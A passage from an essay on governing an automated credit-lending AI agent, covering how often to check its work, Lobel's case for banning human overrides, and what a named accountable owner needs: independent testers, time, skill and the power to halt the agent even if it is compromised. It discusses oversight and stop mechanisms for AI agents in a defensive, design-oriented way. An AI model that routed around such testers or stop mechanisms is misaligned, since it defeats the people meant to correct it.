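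A τ of 0.5 is also lenient, because it allows up to half of the stretches between checks to contain an error. Even with p at 0.999, the board would have to check every 10 steps to have a 99% chance that each stretch was free of errors.

The calculation assumes that p holds in every situation it covers. A credit agent that is right 99.9% of the time overall may be right only 95% of the time about irregular incomes, and a run of such files would then need a check every 13 steps. The calculation also assumes that each stretch starts from a correct state, so the checks have to repair errors as well as find them. In Li and colleagues' example of 100 steps with p at 0.95, eight checkpoints each correct at least 99% of the errors that reach them, so the chance that at least one checkpoint leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. The formula does not require errors to be independent of one another.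 A step with irreversible consequences still needs its own check beforehand, wherever it falls in the interval.

Longer intervals between checks do not settle who may authorize the goal, because p measures correctness relative to a goal that someone has already set. Suppose that on a Monday the board ends its policy of favoring small businesses. Loans that would have been correct on Friday are now mistakes, although the agent has not changed. The board can use the formula to decide how often to check for those mistakes, but the formula would give the same numbers if a vendor or a junior employee had made the change. A very reliable agent makes an unauthorized change more dangerous, because it would pursue the wrong goal for longer before the next check.

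### Lobel's case for removing people

Some legal scholars want the law to do more than allow fewer checks. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues for a right to demand AI, a duty to use it where it outperforms people, and a ban on human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel thinks lawmakers apply a double standard by counting AI's failures without comparing them with those of the people it would replace. Lobel would compare AI and people on performance, access, explainability, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability.

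The law often favors human decisions. When Lobel wrote, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2022 the White House proposed that Americans should be able to opt out of automated systems in favor of a human "where appropriate", according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). It is not always clear what such rights would give people, and Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right. An applicant who insisted on a human decision might get a worse one than the automated system would have made.

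Lobel's best example comes from aviation. In some airspace, aircraft may fly with as little as 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots therefore give up manual control where a small mistake would be most dangerous.

Lobel also supports California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2023 veto of a bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Supporters of the requirement had argued that it would make roads safer and protect the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel wants lawmakers to consider safety and jobs separately. That seems right, since none of the three arguments for keeping humans in some roles is about employment. A legislature may still want to slow automation to protect workers, but requiring safety operators is a poor way to do it if the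 operators make the trucks less safe.

The case against human approval is strong wherever people make the results worse. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Suppose the credit agent refuses 3% of applicants who would have repaid their loans, and 5% when loan officers can overrule it. Letting the officers intervene would then deny loans to another 200 of every 10,000 such applicants. The lender could reasonably forbid officers to overrule the agent in individual cases.

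That still would not justify removing people from every decision about the agent. If most of the agent's mistakes affected cash-paid workers, someone should be able to suspend it for that whole group, even if nobody may overrule it on individual files. The aviation example is similar, because pilots are still on board to take over if the autopilot fails. Lobel also compares people and machines on how well they achieve "agreed upon goals", so someone must choose those goals before the comparison can be made.

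Lobel sometimes treats the evidence as more settled than it is. The essay's list of successes includes COMPAS, a system that US courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend, though Lobel acknowledges that its biases are still debated. A duty to automate would need better evidence for each kind of decision.

Adding a person to an automated process does not necessarily solve its problems. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that the law already influences whether people stay in the loop, often badly. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers respond to concerns about an algorithm by adding a human without considering how the two will work together.

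### When someone is accountable only in name

Suppose the lender follows all of this advice. It dismisses its loan officers, forbids overrides and names its chief risk officer as the owner of the credit agent. A regulator later asks her why the agent has been refusing people who are paid in cash. She didn't know it was, because no report had shown it. Only the vendor can change the agent, and nobody at the lender has assessed a loan in three years.

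One person now fills all the remaining human roles, as the shorter lists suggest could happen, but she is accountable only in name. Koch and Wellbrock warn against making employees "formally responsible but practically powerless". They want anyone who reviews an agent's output to have time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject it. The same danger arises with staff who take the blame for automated systems and with hired directors who sign whatever agents send them.

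Baum and colleagues argue that a person can be *answerable* for a harm, meaning that others can demand their reasons, even if they did nothing wrong. It is enough that their role gave them an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If she could have demanded tests on cash-paid applicants before approving the agent in March, she owes the regulator an answer in October. She might justify what happened, or admit it was wrong but offer a good excuse. If the lender gave her the title in September, when the system was already running and she had no power to change it, she had no such opportunity.

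This explains why she may have to answer for something she could not have foreseen, but it does not ensure that her answer is any good. For that she would need information, time, skill and the power to intervene, and each of these requires restoring supporting roles.

To be informed, she needs a tester that checks the agent and reports to her by a route the agent does not control. The tester does not have to be human. A model that makes different errors from the credit agent could reread files, and an ordinary program could compare refusal rates across types of income.

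She also needs enough time. If she has ten hours a week for escalated cases and each takes 20 minutes, she can decide 30. If the agents send her 300, the lender must give her deputies, narrow what the agents may do, or have another system choose the 30 most important. Such a system would control what she sees, so she should also receive a few randomly chosen cases. How often she overrules the agents would not show whether she has enough time. Koch and Wellbrock point out that a very low rate can mean either that the agents are excellent or that people trust them too much.

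Skill is harder to supply from outside. An AI adviser could explain the agent's refusals to her, but if she can't question the adviser, she is relying on another system she doesn't understand. Like any human reviewer, she would need regular practice without AI. She will also retire one day, and her successor has to learn about lending somewhere, so the lender (or the industry) needs some junior people to assess real loans even though the agent does it better. The lender would have to pay for their work as training.

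Her power to stop the agent depends on contracts and engineering as well as her job title. She needs the right to suspend the agent without the vendor's consent, a stop mechanism that works even when the agent is compromised, and another way to process loans while the agent is stopped. Ghanem suggests holding drills and recording how long a halt takes. Programs and outside contractors can carry out her orders, but the board must give her the authority to issue them. The board should also not pay her a bonus for loan volume, because she may then hesitate to use that authority.

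Finally, somebody has to be able to demand an answer from her. Baum and colleagues note that the people affected by a system need recognized standing and enough resources to challenge it. A refused applicant could use their own AI system to write the complaint and analyze the reply, but the claim would still be the applicant's, and it would achieve little unless a regulator or court had to hear it.

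Most of these supporting roles must be independent of the credit agent but need not be human. The exceptions are the owner, the people learning to succeed her, and the people entitled to question her. Even if the lender used human testers, it would need far fewer of them than the loan officers it once needed. Reading 10,000 files a month at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of 21 full-time employees. Rereading a sample of 500 files every quarter would take about 167 hours, or a third of one employee's time.

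A firm that won't pay for these roles could give the agent less authority. Alternatively, it could admit that no individual can answer for particular loans and rely on the company's duty to compensate customers, backed by enough assets or insurance. Either is better than naming an accountable owner who has no power, because customers and regulators will then assume that somebody is in control.
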